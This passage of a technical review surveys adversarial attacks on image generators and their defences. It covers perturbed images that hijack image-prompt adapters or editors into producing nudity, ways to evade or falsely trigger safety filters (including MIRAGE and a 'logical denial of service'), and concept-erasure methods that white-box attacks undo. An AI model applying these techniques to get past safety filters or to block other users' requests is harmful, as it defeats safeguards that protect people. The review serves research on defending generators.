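The twelfth pipeline, IDM-VTON, generates images of a person wearing a garment from a shop picture. It produced nudity in 56.2 percent of images when given altered garment pictures, compared with 0.2 percent when given clean ones. The attack did not target IDM-VTON's separate network for the garment's texture. Chen and colleagues report that the attack also worked on two hosted services, IDM-VTON's online demo and Kolors, but give no comparable success rates for them.

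The main results come from pictures saved in a lossless format, so they do not cover the resizing and JPEG compression that many websites apply. Both weaken perturbations in pictures meant for editing. The successful attacks on hosted services suggest that some altered reference images survive ordinary processing, but they do not show how many would.

### Checking the reference image or the output

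A filter can compare the reference image with a forbidden word because CLIP puts images and text in the same vector space. For the single-vector adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average similarity to the word "nudity" was 0.17 for clean paintings and 0.30 for altered ones. The spread within each group was small, so a threshold between the two averages should catch most of the altered paintings.

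The groups were closer on Kolors, at 0.145 and 0.231, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.022. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best threshold would misclassify about 2 percent of each group. That estimate assumes the attacker does not try to evade the filter. *AdvI2I* (2024) describes an adaptive attack on image editors that reduces the resemblance between altered pictures and forbidden concepts, which is the signal this filter relies on.

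Output filters missed some sexual images even without an attack designed to evade them. NudeNet missed 4.4 to 14.4 percent, depending on the pipeline, and Stable Diffusion's filter missed 3.2 to 6.4 percent. Chen and colleagues also made a reference image, and the images generated from it got past the filter on Kolors's website about 60 percent of the time.

Concept removal has a related weakness. ESD-u, which fine-tunes the denoiser to stop it producing nudity, allowed nudity in 35.4 percent of images under an elaborate text attack. Altered paintings fed through an image prompt adapter raised the rate to nearly 80 percent. Neither filters nor concept removal can give the user the harbour scene in the right style, because the vectors that reach the denoiser no longer describe the painting.

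### A harmless prompt with an altered photograph

Images can also override a prompt without an adapter. In *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) perturbed the photograph to be edited and left the prompt unchanged. The perturbation enters through the autoencoder and pushes the edited region towards a target picture. The attack is white-box because it needs gradients through the encoder, denoiser and decoder.

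Wang and colleagues used 50 photographs and 20 prompts with no sensitive words. When the target was sexual content, Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged 80 percent of the results from the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 percent from Kandinsky 2.2, another open model. A second detector, Q16, flagged 48 and 24 percent. They average the two detectors' rates, which hides this disagreement, and they don't report a rate for unaltered photographs.

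The attacker does not need to know the prompt in advance. Photographs computed for one prompt succeeded on average 62 percent of the time with that prompt and 57 to 62 percent of the time with four others.

A defence that inspects only the prompt can't stop this attack, however accurate it is, because the prompt is harmless. Restricting users to prompts written by the app's operator doesn't stop it either. These limits follow from the attack's design and don't depend on its exact success rates. The operator has to check the photograph or the result as well.

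Checking the generated images with a known filter is not enough either. Six people judged whether the images that got past Stable Diffusion 1.5's built-in filter were forbidden. Sexual images got through in 12 percent of cases and disturbing ones in 42 percent. When the attack also targeted the filter, the figures rose to 74 and 88 percent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a misalignment between text and images. Using a simplified denoiser with one cross-attention layer, they argue that for any fixed prompt, some input latent will produce the desired output. But any image editor's output must depend on the input photograph. They also do not show that a small change in pixels can produce the required latent, and their published algorithm does not limit the size of the change, although they call the perturbations imperceptible.

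They also present their attack as the first to manipulate the output by altering only images, but *AdvI2I* had described such an attack a year earlier. Both attacks alter the picture being edited, whereas the hijacking attack alters a reference image.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack transfers poorly between architectures. Photographs computed on Kandinsky 2.2 succeeded in only 11 percent of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack on image prompt adapters is easier to carry out because the attacker needs only the encoder.

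### Replacing the image encoder

A better defence would make the encoder give nearly the same vectors for the altered painting as for the clean one. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained such an encoder with a method called FARE. It works like the typo training for text encoders, with perturbed pictures in place of misspelled captions. For each picture x, the loss is:

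L(x) = max ‖ f_θ(x′) − f₀(x) ‖², where no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε

f₀ is the original encoder and f_θ is the copy being trained. Training took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2 percent of the computation needed to train CLIP. An operator can swap in the new encoder without retraining the adapter.

Chen and colleagues trained a version of ViT-H/14 with a budget of 4/255 and tested it on paintings, faces and garments. For three of the pipelines, the table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity, then the percentage that Stable Diffusion's filter flagged. All figures are for λ = 1.

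| Pipeline | Original encoder, altered picture | Hardened encoder, altered picture | Hardened encoder, clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, grid adapter | 70.6 / 94.6 | 4.1 / 33.8 | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| SDXL, grid adapter | 54.5 / 95.8 | 2.1 / 26.9 | 0.5 / 7.3 |
| IDM-VTON | 56.2 / 83.3 | 1.2 / 7.8 | 0.1 / 5.6 |

The hardened encoder almost eliminated nudity, although the safety filter still flagged more images from altered paintings than from clean ones. It also recovered much of the intended content. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP similarity between the output and the clean painting was 0.66 when the user supplied the altered copy, compared with 0.73 for the clean one.

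The hardened encoder reduced fidelity much more for faces than for garments. For clean garments, its results were almost the same as the original encoder's, with a CLIP similarity of 0.98. For faces, even without an attack, the identity score between the swapped face and the one the user had chosen fell from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the small number of faces in ImageNet, and suggest that retraining the adapter with the new encoder might help.

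It is less certain how well the defence would withstand an attacker who prepared for it. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the altered pictures against the hardened encoder, though their threat model gives the attacker access to every public encoder the service uses, which suggests that they did. If they reused the old pictures, the low rates might show only that the attack failed to transfer. Pictures computed on the ordinary ViT-H/14 with twice the budget had a flagged rate of only 25.9 percent on an SDXL pipeline with a different, unhardened encoder, close to the 26.9 percent in the table.

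Schlarmann and colleagues provide separate evidence that the training gives partial robustness. They attacked LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP, on captioning and question answering. An attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered its average score from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original encoder and from 65.0 to 26.3 with the hardened one.

Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to diffusion-based purification. Purification seemed to work about as well as the hardened encoder when the attack ignored the purifier's randomness, but it did clearly worse when the attack accounted for that randomness by averaging over 16 runs.

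A provider could instead keep its encoder private. The attacker would then need a substitute, and *MIRAGE* notes that many CLIP variants are available. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, adversarial images transferred weakly when computed on the ordinary ViT-H/14 but much better when computed on the hardened version. At a budget of 16/255, the flagged rate rose from 25.9 to 73.6 percent on SDXL and from 12.8 to 52.4 percent on Kolors. A hardened encoder that protects one service can therefore help attackers against another if its weights are public.

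## Safety filters that can be evaded or falsely triggered

Many operators rely on safety filters instead of hardening an encoder. Some attackers try to get forbidden content past a filter, and others try to make it block something harmless. Many filters score a prompt or picture and compare the score with a threshold, so both attacks aim to move the score across that threshold.

### Three positions for a filter

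A filter can check the prompt, the uploaded image or the finished image. Checking the prompt takes the least compute, because the service can reject a request before generating anything. But a prompt filter can't detect an altered photograph, so editors and image prompt adapters also need a filter on the input image. A filter on the finished image can catch forbidden content whether it came from the prompt or the input image, but the service has to generate images that it then withholds. Services often combine several filters and release an image only if it passes them all.

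Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a filter on the finished image. Its developers published the code without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it operates. CLIP's image encoder E turns the generated picture x into a vector. The program compares this with 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, which CLIP's text encoder had produced from short descriptions of forbidden content. It blacks out the picture if, for any j,

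cos( E(x), cⱼ ) > τⱼ

The thresholds τⱼ run from 0.18 to 0.22. They require a closer match than these numbers suggest, because even a caption that fits a picture well scores only about 0.3. Three more vectors represent depictions of children. If a picture is close enough to one of these, the program lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes it more likely to block the picture.

The developers withheld the descriptions to spare users the explicit wording. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly by passing lists of words through the same CLIP model and looking for identical vectors. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the filter lets violent pictures through without any attack, and changing the thresholds would not fix that.

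The filter also blocks harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP evidently places pictures of Trump close to a forbidden description for reasons unrelated to nudity.

### Missed content against false alarms

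In an invented example with a single forbidden concept, five forbidden pictures score 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.27. Ten harmless pictures score 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.21.

| Threshold | Forbidden pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.19 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.23 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

No threshold classifies every picture correctly, because one harmless picture scores higher than two of the forbidden ones. False alarms also matter more than they appear to in the table, because most requests are harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 pictures were forbidden, a threshold of 0.19 would block 8 of those 10 along with 99 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked pictures would be harmless.

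An attacker changes the score while the threshold stays fixed. With the threshold at 0.19, the forbidden picture at 0.22 has to lose only 0.03 to get through, and the harmless picture at 0.15 has to gain just over 0.04 to be blocked. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) notes that, to evade a prompt filter, a search can push a prompt's similarity score just below the threshold while preserving the prompt's meaning.

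### Detection rates in JailbreakDiffBench

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared many filters on the same material. It tested prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts, all real requests to an image generator, and on 5,750 forbidden ones. Of the forbidden prompts, 3,750 had been labelled by people and 2,000 came from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that disguises forbidden requests. It tested image filters on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 forbidden pictures, generated by ten models and labelled by people.

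| Filter | Checks | Forbidden content detected | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| Azure moderation | Prompt | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | Prompt | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
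| Q16 (uses CLIP features) | Image | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector (uses CLIP features) | Image | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Azure moderation | Image | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Image | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| LlavaGuard | Image | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o detected more forbidden prompts than any other filter tested, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, which would make a service nearly unusable. Showing GPT-4o-mini some labelled examples halved its false alarms but lowered its detection rate by seven percentage points. GPT-4o did far better on images, although the harmless images came from prompts that ranked low for harmfulness, so they were probably easy to recognize as harmless.

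OpenAI's prompt filter caught 71 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts but only 16 percent of the disinformation prompts and 5 percent of those that infringed copyright, so disguised prompts were not the main reason for low detection. Its overall rate therefore depends heavily on which subjects the benchmark counts as forbidden. The same applies to its score on images, because the service checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, as Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) note in *Old Tricks, New Models*. They also sent about 600,000 queries to image filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Google and found that people can still evade all three with little effort. They advise operators to use such a filter only as one layer of several.

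Combining filters helps most when they fail on different requests. GPT-4o-mini misses 16 percent of forbidden prompts, and the Multihead Detector misses 46 percent of forbidden images. If these misses were independent, 7.5 percent of forbidden requests would get past both. At least one of the two filters would also wrongly flag about 17 percent of harmless requests.

Jin and colleagues attacked this pair of filters with 400 forbidden prompts, five methods of disguising them and seven image generators. Two of the methods got past both filters about half the time or more, up to 58.5 percent. But no method produced images that GPT-4o judged forbidden in more than 8.25 percent of attempts, and human annotators confirmed most of those judgments. Many disguised prompts had apparently lost the content that made them forbidden, so the bypass rate alone greatly exaggerates the danger. The comparison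 doesn't include results for the 400 original prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 8.25 percent was due to the disguise.

An attacker can also target several filters at once. A single prompt can pass the prompt filter and produce a forbidden image that passes the output filter, and an attacker who uploads a photograph can alter that too. MMA-Diffusion attacks through both text and images, but Jin and colleagues tested only the text half, so the low success rates they measured do not cover combined attacks. Wang and colleagues' altered photographs, described in the previous section, produced many more undetected forbidden images when the alterations were also designed to evade the output filter.

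### Photographs that commercial editors refuse

A false alarm can help the owner of a photograph prevent others from editing it. PhotoGuard and similar protections try to spoil the edited image, which requires access to the weights of the editing model or a closely related one. *MIRAGE*, from June 2026, proposes altering the photograph so that the editing service's safety filter flags it and the service refuses to edit it, whatever the prompt.

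The providers keep their filters private, so the method relies on transfer from eight open models. Most of them are CLIP-style encoders. The targets are five images and three texts with sexual content, which all three providers prohibit. For an altered photograph x′, each encoder Fᵢ gives a score equal to its average similarity to the targets y:

φᵢ(x′) = average over y of cos( Fᵢ(x′), Fᵢ(y) )

The program then solves

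maximise φ₁(x′) + … + φ₈(x′) while no pixel changes by more than ε

One of the eight models, ShieldGemma 2, is an open moderation model, and its φ is its own estimate that the picture is unsafe. The calculation resembles the hijacking attack on image prompt adapters, except that it causes a refusal instead of a forbidden picture. Using many encoders makes the perturbation less likely to exploit a quirk of only one. With a budget of 8/255, cutting the number of models from eight to four lowered the refusal rate of xAI's Grok from 75 to 52 percent.

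These encoders accept only small pictures, often 224 by 224 pixels, so at each step the program scores a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and 16 random full-resolution patches, of which it counts only the eight that best match the targets. Removing the patches cut Grok's refusal rate at the same budget from 75 to 17 percent. The program also applies random cropping, resizing, blurring or JPEG compression during optimization so that the perturbation still works after such changes. Processing a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 15 minutes on one graphics card.

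The main test used 148 pictures, a budget of 16/255 and the editors that the three companies offered in June 2026. The table gives the percentage of edits that failed:

| Protection | OpenAI GPT-Image-2 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | xAI Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| BlurGuard | 9.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
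| TDAE | 14.2 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Repeated queries to OpenAI's public filter | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| MIRAGE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |

The first four rows are protections computed on FLUX.2-klein. In the examples, PhotoGuard and TDAE degraded that model's edits, but the commercial editors still produced good results. A vision-language model judged whether those edits had failed, so the figures may include some of the editors' ordinary mistakes. For MIRAGE and the query-based attack, only an explicit refusal counted. The table has no row for unaltered pictures, but the services probably refuse very few of them, since they refused at most 4.1 percent of the pictures from the query-based attack.

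The high refusal rates depend on a large budget. In a test with 48 photographs of people, all three services refused every photograph at 16/255. At 4/255, they refused 50, 17 and 23 percent. The main tests of SRIM, the protection designed to survive resizing, used this smaller budget. Larger budgets leave visible marks, so an owner has to choose between a clean photograph and reliable protection.

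Success also depends on each provider's policy. When the targets were violent instead of sexual, Gemini's refusals at the full budget fell to 27 percent, while Grok's stayed at 96 percent. *MIRAGE* reports that results on Grok fluctuated between early and mid-June, and suggests that providers may update their filters without notice. A photograph's protection from an editor may therefore lapse within a week, and the owner would have to test it again to find out.

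### Processing and purification

The same 48 photographs went through several treatments before reaching the editors. These are the refusal rates in percent:

| Treatment | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shrinking to half size | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Greyscale | 89.6 | 77.1 | 85.4 |
| Square crop, as on social media | 73.0 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
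| Purification with FLUX.2-klein | 56.2 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| Counter-perturbation from four public encoders | 8.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

JPEG compression had no effect here, whereas a milder setting removed most of SRIM's effect. The larger budget and the compression during optimisation probably both help the perturbation survive. The filter also either refuses an image or accepts it, so a photograph that scores well above the threshold can lose part of its score and still be refused, while an edit improves gradually as the perturbation is removed.

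Purification got a fifth to almost half of the photographs past the filters. The counter-perturbation, which lowers the similarity to the forbidden targets, got through about nine times in ten, but it also damaged the pictures. When edits in which a vision-language model no longer recognised the person were also counted as failures, its failure rate rose to 48 percent on GPT-Image-2 but stayed below 15 percent on the other two models. A determined forger with some technical skill can therefore defeat the protection using the same kind of public encoder that the owner used to create it.

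A forger can also edit the photograph with an open model that runs without a filter. *MIRAGE* suggests adding a PhotoGuard-style loss for that case, and gives example pictures in which the combination worked against editors with and without a filter. The added loss would help only if the photograph's owner guessed which open model the forger would use.

### Refusals as an attack on other users

A perturbation that makes a service refuse an owner's photograph would also make it refuse anyone else's request that included the picture. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rival company or other attacker could exploit this by posting altered pictures of pets or landscapes on public websites. Other people download the pictures, and a service then rejects their harmless requests. The paper calls this a logical denial of service. Unlike an ordinary denial-of-service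 attack, which overloads a server, it leaves the server running and causes the service's safety rules to block customers' requests.

Shi and colleagues tested this attack on four guard models, which judge an image and a prompt together. The attacker does not know what users will type, so the perturbation has to work with any prompt. Matching one forbidden picture was unreliable because the perturbation copied that picture's peculiarities, so they matched the features of a varied collection of forbidden pictures, much like MIRAGE's use of several targets. The attack succeeded 78 to 84 percent of the time with simulated users.

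These attacks assumed full access to the guard's weights, but keeping a filter private may not prevent them. MIRAGE caused refusals in at least 88 percent of cases on the three commercial services without such access. It was meant to help owners block edits to their images, but a stranger could trigger the same refusals by adding the altered pixels to a popular stock photograph. A service couldn't tell from the picture alone whether the person who altered it had the right to block the edit.

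Shi and colleagues expect users to lose trust in a filter that keeps raising false alarms, and some operators might respond by switching it off. Repeated alarms could also lead to sanctions against innocent users. It is difficult to say how much worse this would be than ordinary over-blocking. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns that a study's design can produce near-zero false-alarm rates on unaltered images. If researchers first discard every harmless image that the guard flags, they remove the ordinary false alarms before counting them.

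*MIRAGE* argues that owners have an advantage because providers would rather refuse a harmless edit than risk a lawsuit over a harmful one. This is plausible while false alarms are rare, but if altered pictures became common enough to drive customers away, providers would have a strong reason to harden their filters, perhaps with the same encoder training that protects image prompt adapters. Filters that ignored small perturbations would stop the denial of service but also remove the owners' protection.

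### SafeGuider

A filter that relies on a single similarity score gives an attacker an obvious target. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a trained classifier to filter prompts. Text encoders such as CLIP's add an end marker to every prompt, and the marker's vector contains information from all the words before it. Qi and colleagues found that these vectors form separate clusters for harmless prompts, prompts that rely on euphemism and prompts with meaningless inserted strings.

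A three-layer network turns the marker's 768 numbers into a safety score p between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = − (average of log p over harmless prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over unsafe prompts)

A harmless prompt that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. The data consisted of 9,275 harmless and 10,585 unsafe prompts, about a fifth of which were used for testing.

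A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the generator. For any other prompt, the program measures how much removing each token raises the score. It then searches for a subset of the tokens that scores at least 0.8 and still resembles the original request. The user receives an image generated from the remaining tokens instead of a refusal.

The next table covers three test sets that Qi and colleagues did not use for training. I2P and P4D contain unsafe prompts, and COCO contains ordinary captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the images.

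| Filter | I2P, sexual prompts missed | P4D prompts missed | Harmless COCO captions blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 91.0% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Azure moderation | 82.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's original filter | 40.3% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| SafeGuider's classifier | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

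The 5.48 percent on I2P was SafeGuider's worst result on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.1 the rate was 6.44 percent. SafeGuider had little effect on harmless prompts. The average CLIP score for COCO captions stayed at 28.41, and the classifier flagged 0.70 percent of a second set of captions. The full system raised the average time per prompt from 64.98 to 76.85 seconds. The classifier alone adds only 0.04 seconds, so nearly all of the increase comes from the search for safe wording, which most harmless prompts skip.

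Both columns that favour SafeGuider may overstate its performance. The harmless prompts in training and testing were all captions of existing pictures, which read quite differently from the requests people type into an image generator, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise captions. Testing it on the 10,000 real requests in JailbreakDiffBench would show whether its false-alarm rate stays as low. The I2P labels are also unreliable. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel that collection, the labellers judged 36 percent of its prompts to be safe or irrelevant. Some of SafeGuider's recorded successes on I2P may therefore be false alarms.

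Rewriting flagged prompts so that users still get a picture is less safe than refusing them. If the service refused flagged prompts, only 5.5 percent of the I2P prompts would reach the generator. With rewriting, a detector found 83 percent less nudity than in the unprotected model's images, so about 17 percent remained. An operator who cares most about preventing forbidden images could use the classifier alone.

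Qi and colleagues also tested SafeGuider against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. The attack minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one for producing forbidden images and one for getting past the classifier. When all the weight was on evasion, 7.34 percent of the prompts got through but only 13 percent of those produced nudity, for an overall success rate of about 1 percent. The most effective weighting raised this to 1.84 percent, compared with 0.46 percent for prompts not designed against SafeGuider. The two aims conflict because the end marker's vector helps steer the image, so removing the forbidden meaning from the vector tends to remove it from the image too.

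This is good evidence that the classifier resists one family of attacks, but only on one set of prompts and one old model. It also assumes that the attacker can submit only text. Replacing the end marker's vector with one from a harmless prompt gets past the classifier, but Qi and colleagues dismiss this because no real prompt would produce the resulting set of vectors. A service that accepted precomputed text embeddings, as the software for FLUX.2 allows, would let an attacker submit those vectors directly. *AEGIS* (2026) also reports withstanding attackers who know the defence, but it steers attention heads inside the generator during denoising instead of filtering the input.

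## Removing concepts from a model and which module to harden

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off its safety filter. Concept removal changes the model itself so it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, such as nudity, an artist's style or one person's face. If it works, a developer can publish the weights without relying on a separate filter.

The content can instead be kept out of the training data, but this requires training the model again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

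### Erased Stable Diffusion

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only a short description of the concept and no pictures. It trains a copy of the denoiser while the original stays frozen. For the concept c, the original makes one prediction with the description, n̂₀(zₜ, t, c), and one with an empty prompt, n̂₀(zₜ, t). The loss for the copy n̂_θ is

L_ESD = average of ‖ n̂_θ(zₜ, t, c) − [ n̂₀(zₜ, t) − η · ( n̂₀(zₜ, t, c) − n̂₀(zₜ, t) ) ] ‖²

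The difference in round brackets is the direction in which the concept moves the image. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this difference, and ESD trains the copy to subtract η times the difference.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept. Guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With η = 1, the copy learns to predict −0.1 for the concept. If its empty-prompt prediction stays at 0.2, the same guidance now gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, which pushes the image away from the concept.

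Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it, which suits an artist's style. Training the other layers of the U-Net (ESD-u) removes the concept more generally, which suits nudity, because the model can produce nudity from prompts that don't mention it. ESD-u also alters more of what it was meant to leave alone. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles changed too.

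They claimed that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests contradict this.

### Removed concepts come back

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven versions of concept removal on FLUX.1-dev, using 109 prompts associated with nudity. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity as written and after a white-box attack altered them. The number after ESD appears to be the strength η.

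| Removal method | Original prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 98.2 |
| AC | 32.1 | 85.3 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 79.8 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 82.6 |
| ESD-1 | 21.1 | 76.1 |
| ESD-3 | 14.7 | 70.6 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 64.2 |

Even the most resistant model produced nudity for almost two-thirds of the adversarial prompts. The attack takes more than 20 minutes per prompt and often spoils the image. But users who hold the weights can also retrain the model. When Jiang and colleagues retrained a small part of each edited model, the rates rose to between 72 and 99 percent.

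The choice of attack greatly affects the result of testing a defence. An older attack designed around CLIP lowered ESD-1's rate from 21.1 to 11.0 percent, so a developer who tested only with that attack would conclude that the removal was robust.

Violence was harder to remove. The unedited model produced violent images for 65.5 percent of a second set of prompts, and the edited models still did so for 48.5 to 64.7 percent without any attack.

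### AdvUnlearn's inner attack and outer objective

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, a method that makes the attack part of concept removal by alternating between an attacker's step and a defender's step.

The attacker's step looks for an altered prompt c* that makes the edited model behave as the original did when asked for the forbidden concept:

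c* = the c′ that minimises ‖ n̂_θ(zₜ, t, c′) − n̂₀(zₜ, t, c) ‖²

To avoid a slow search over words, the program adjusts a numerical prefix to the prompt over 30 gradient steps. The defender's step then updates the weights θ to remove whatever c* brought back, while a second term protects ordinary images:

minimise over θ: L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · average of ‖ n̂_θ(zₜ, t, r) − n̂₀(zₜ, t, r) ‖²

Here r is one of 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" and an object. A language model screened out anything related to the concept. The weight γ is 0.3 for nudity. Unlike the training that hardened text encoders against typos, AdvUnlearn has to change the model's output for one concept while preserving it for the rest.

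### Denoiser or text encoder?

ESD normally edits the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to each module of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in turn, then tested the resulting models against an attack not used in training. The last column shows the FID on harmless captions.

| Method for removing nudity | Module edited | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
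| ESD with inner attack, no protection for ordinary images | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the U-Net, the inner attack made removal more robust but damaged ordinary images, and protecting those images lost most of the added robustness. In the text encoder, plain ESD stopped nearly every attack but ruined the model for other uses. AdvUnlearn kept much of that robustness, with an FID close to the original model's. It was more robust than both adversarially trained U-Nets and had a better FID, so the text encoder's advantage doesn't depend on how one weighs safety against quality.

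However, AdvUnlearn made images follow harmless prompts less closely, which FID does not measure. The CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 0.311 to 0.290 with AdvUnlearn, compared with 0.302 for ordinary ESD.

The same approach worked better on narrower concepts. For Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for ESD. For churches, they succeeded 6 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ESD. Editing only the encoder's first layer was enough to remove styles and objects, but removing nudity required editing many layers.

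Training takes about 22 hours on one graphics card (1,000 iterations at 78.57 seconds each). Cutting the inner attack to a single step reduces this to about 3.4 hours but raises the attack success rate for nudity from 21.13 to 28.87 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the hardened encoder, without further training, into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community models, DreamShaper and Protogen:

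| Model | Attack success, original encoder | Attack success, hardened encoder | FID, original / hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 / 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 / 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 / 24.47 |

The hardened encoder's protection transferred fully to the closely related version 1.5, but DreamShaper remained easy to attack. A hardened encoder therefore does not protect every model that accepts the same text vectors.

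The text encoder is a good place to stop adversarial prompts because every prompt passes through it. But the denoiser behind it can still draw the forbidden concept. An attack that replaces a word's vector with a learned one succeeded 39 percent of the time for nudity and 36 percent for churches. Image prompt adapters bypass the text encoder, so hardening it would do nothing against an altered reference image.

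Hardening only the text encoder also gives up the main advantage of concept removal, which is that it is harder to undo than a filter. The original CLIP encoder is public, so a user who holds the weights can swap it back in about as easily as switching off a filter. Applying AdvUnlearn to the text encoder makes more sense for a hosted service, where the operator controls which components run.

### Removal in transformer models

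*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) notes that most earlier erasure methods don't apply directly to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which lack separate cross-attention layers and use T5 alongside CLIP. Its method, HiRM, edits only the CLIP encoder. Putting the edited encoder into FLUX.1-dev cut nudity by almost half and left the CLIP score on ordinary captions unchanged. The rest may persist because T5 still passes the concept to the denoiser.

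*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), which tried to stop models from writing offensive words in images, called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. It attributes this to the model's noise schedule, which adapts to the input. That judgement looks too strong for transformers in general, since Jiang and colleagues' version of ESD halved nudity on FLUX.1-dev when nobody attacked the model. ESD's loss is easy to adapt to rectified-flow models, because their predicted direction can replace the predicted noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes such a version, which also penalises attention to the concept's words. It also describes DVE, which needs no training and uses the difference between the directions for the unwanted concept and for a chosen substitute. ESD remains a baseline for new work, including *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which treats removal as reward maximisation.

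### Covering unsafe prompts and sparing harmless ones

Some safeguards leave the weights alone and edit the text vectors while the model runs. SAFREE, for example, computes a set of "unsafe" directions once and removes them from prompts. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examined whether one such set can work for every kind of harm. They measured how much of the unsafe vocabulary a set of directions U covers:

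coverage = average over terms s of ‖ Uᵀφ(s) ‖² / ‖ φ(s) ‖²

where φ(s) is the text encoder's vector for the term s. If a vector is (3, 4) and U contains only the first axis, the coverage is 9/25, or 36 percent.

One experiment used 30 terms from each of seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. Directions fitted to six categories covered the seventh much less well, and adding more directions didn't close the gap. Together, the 210 terms had an effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions they occupy) of about 187, so almost every term seems to have its own direction.

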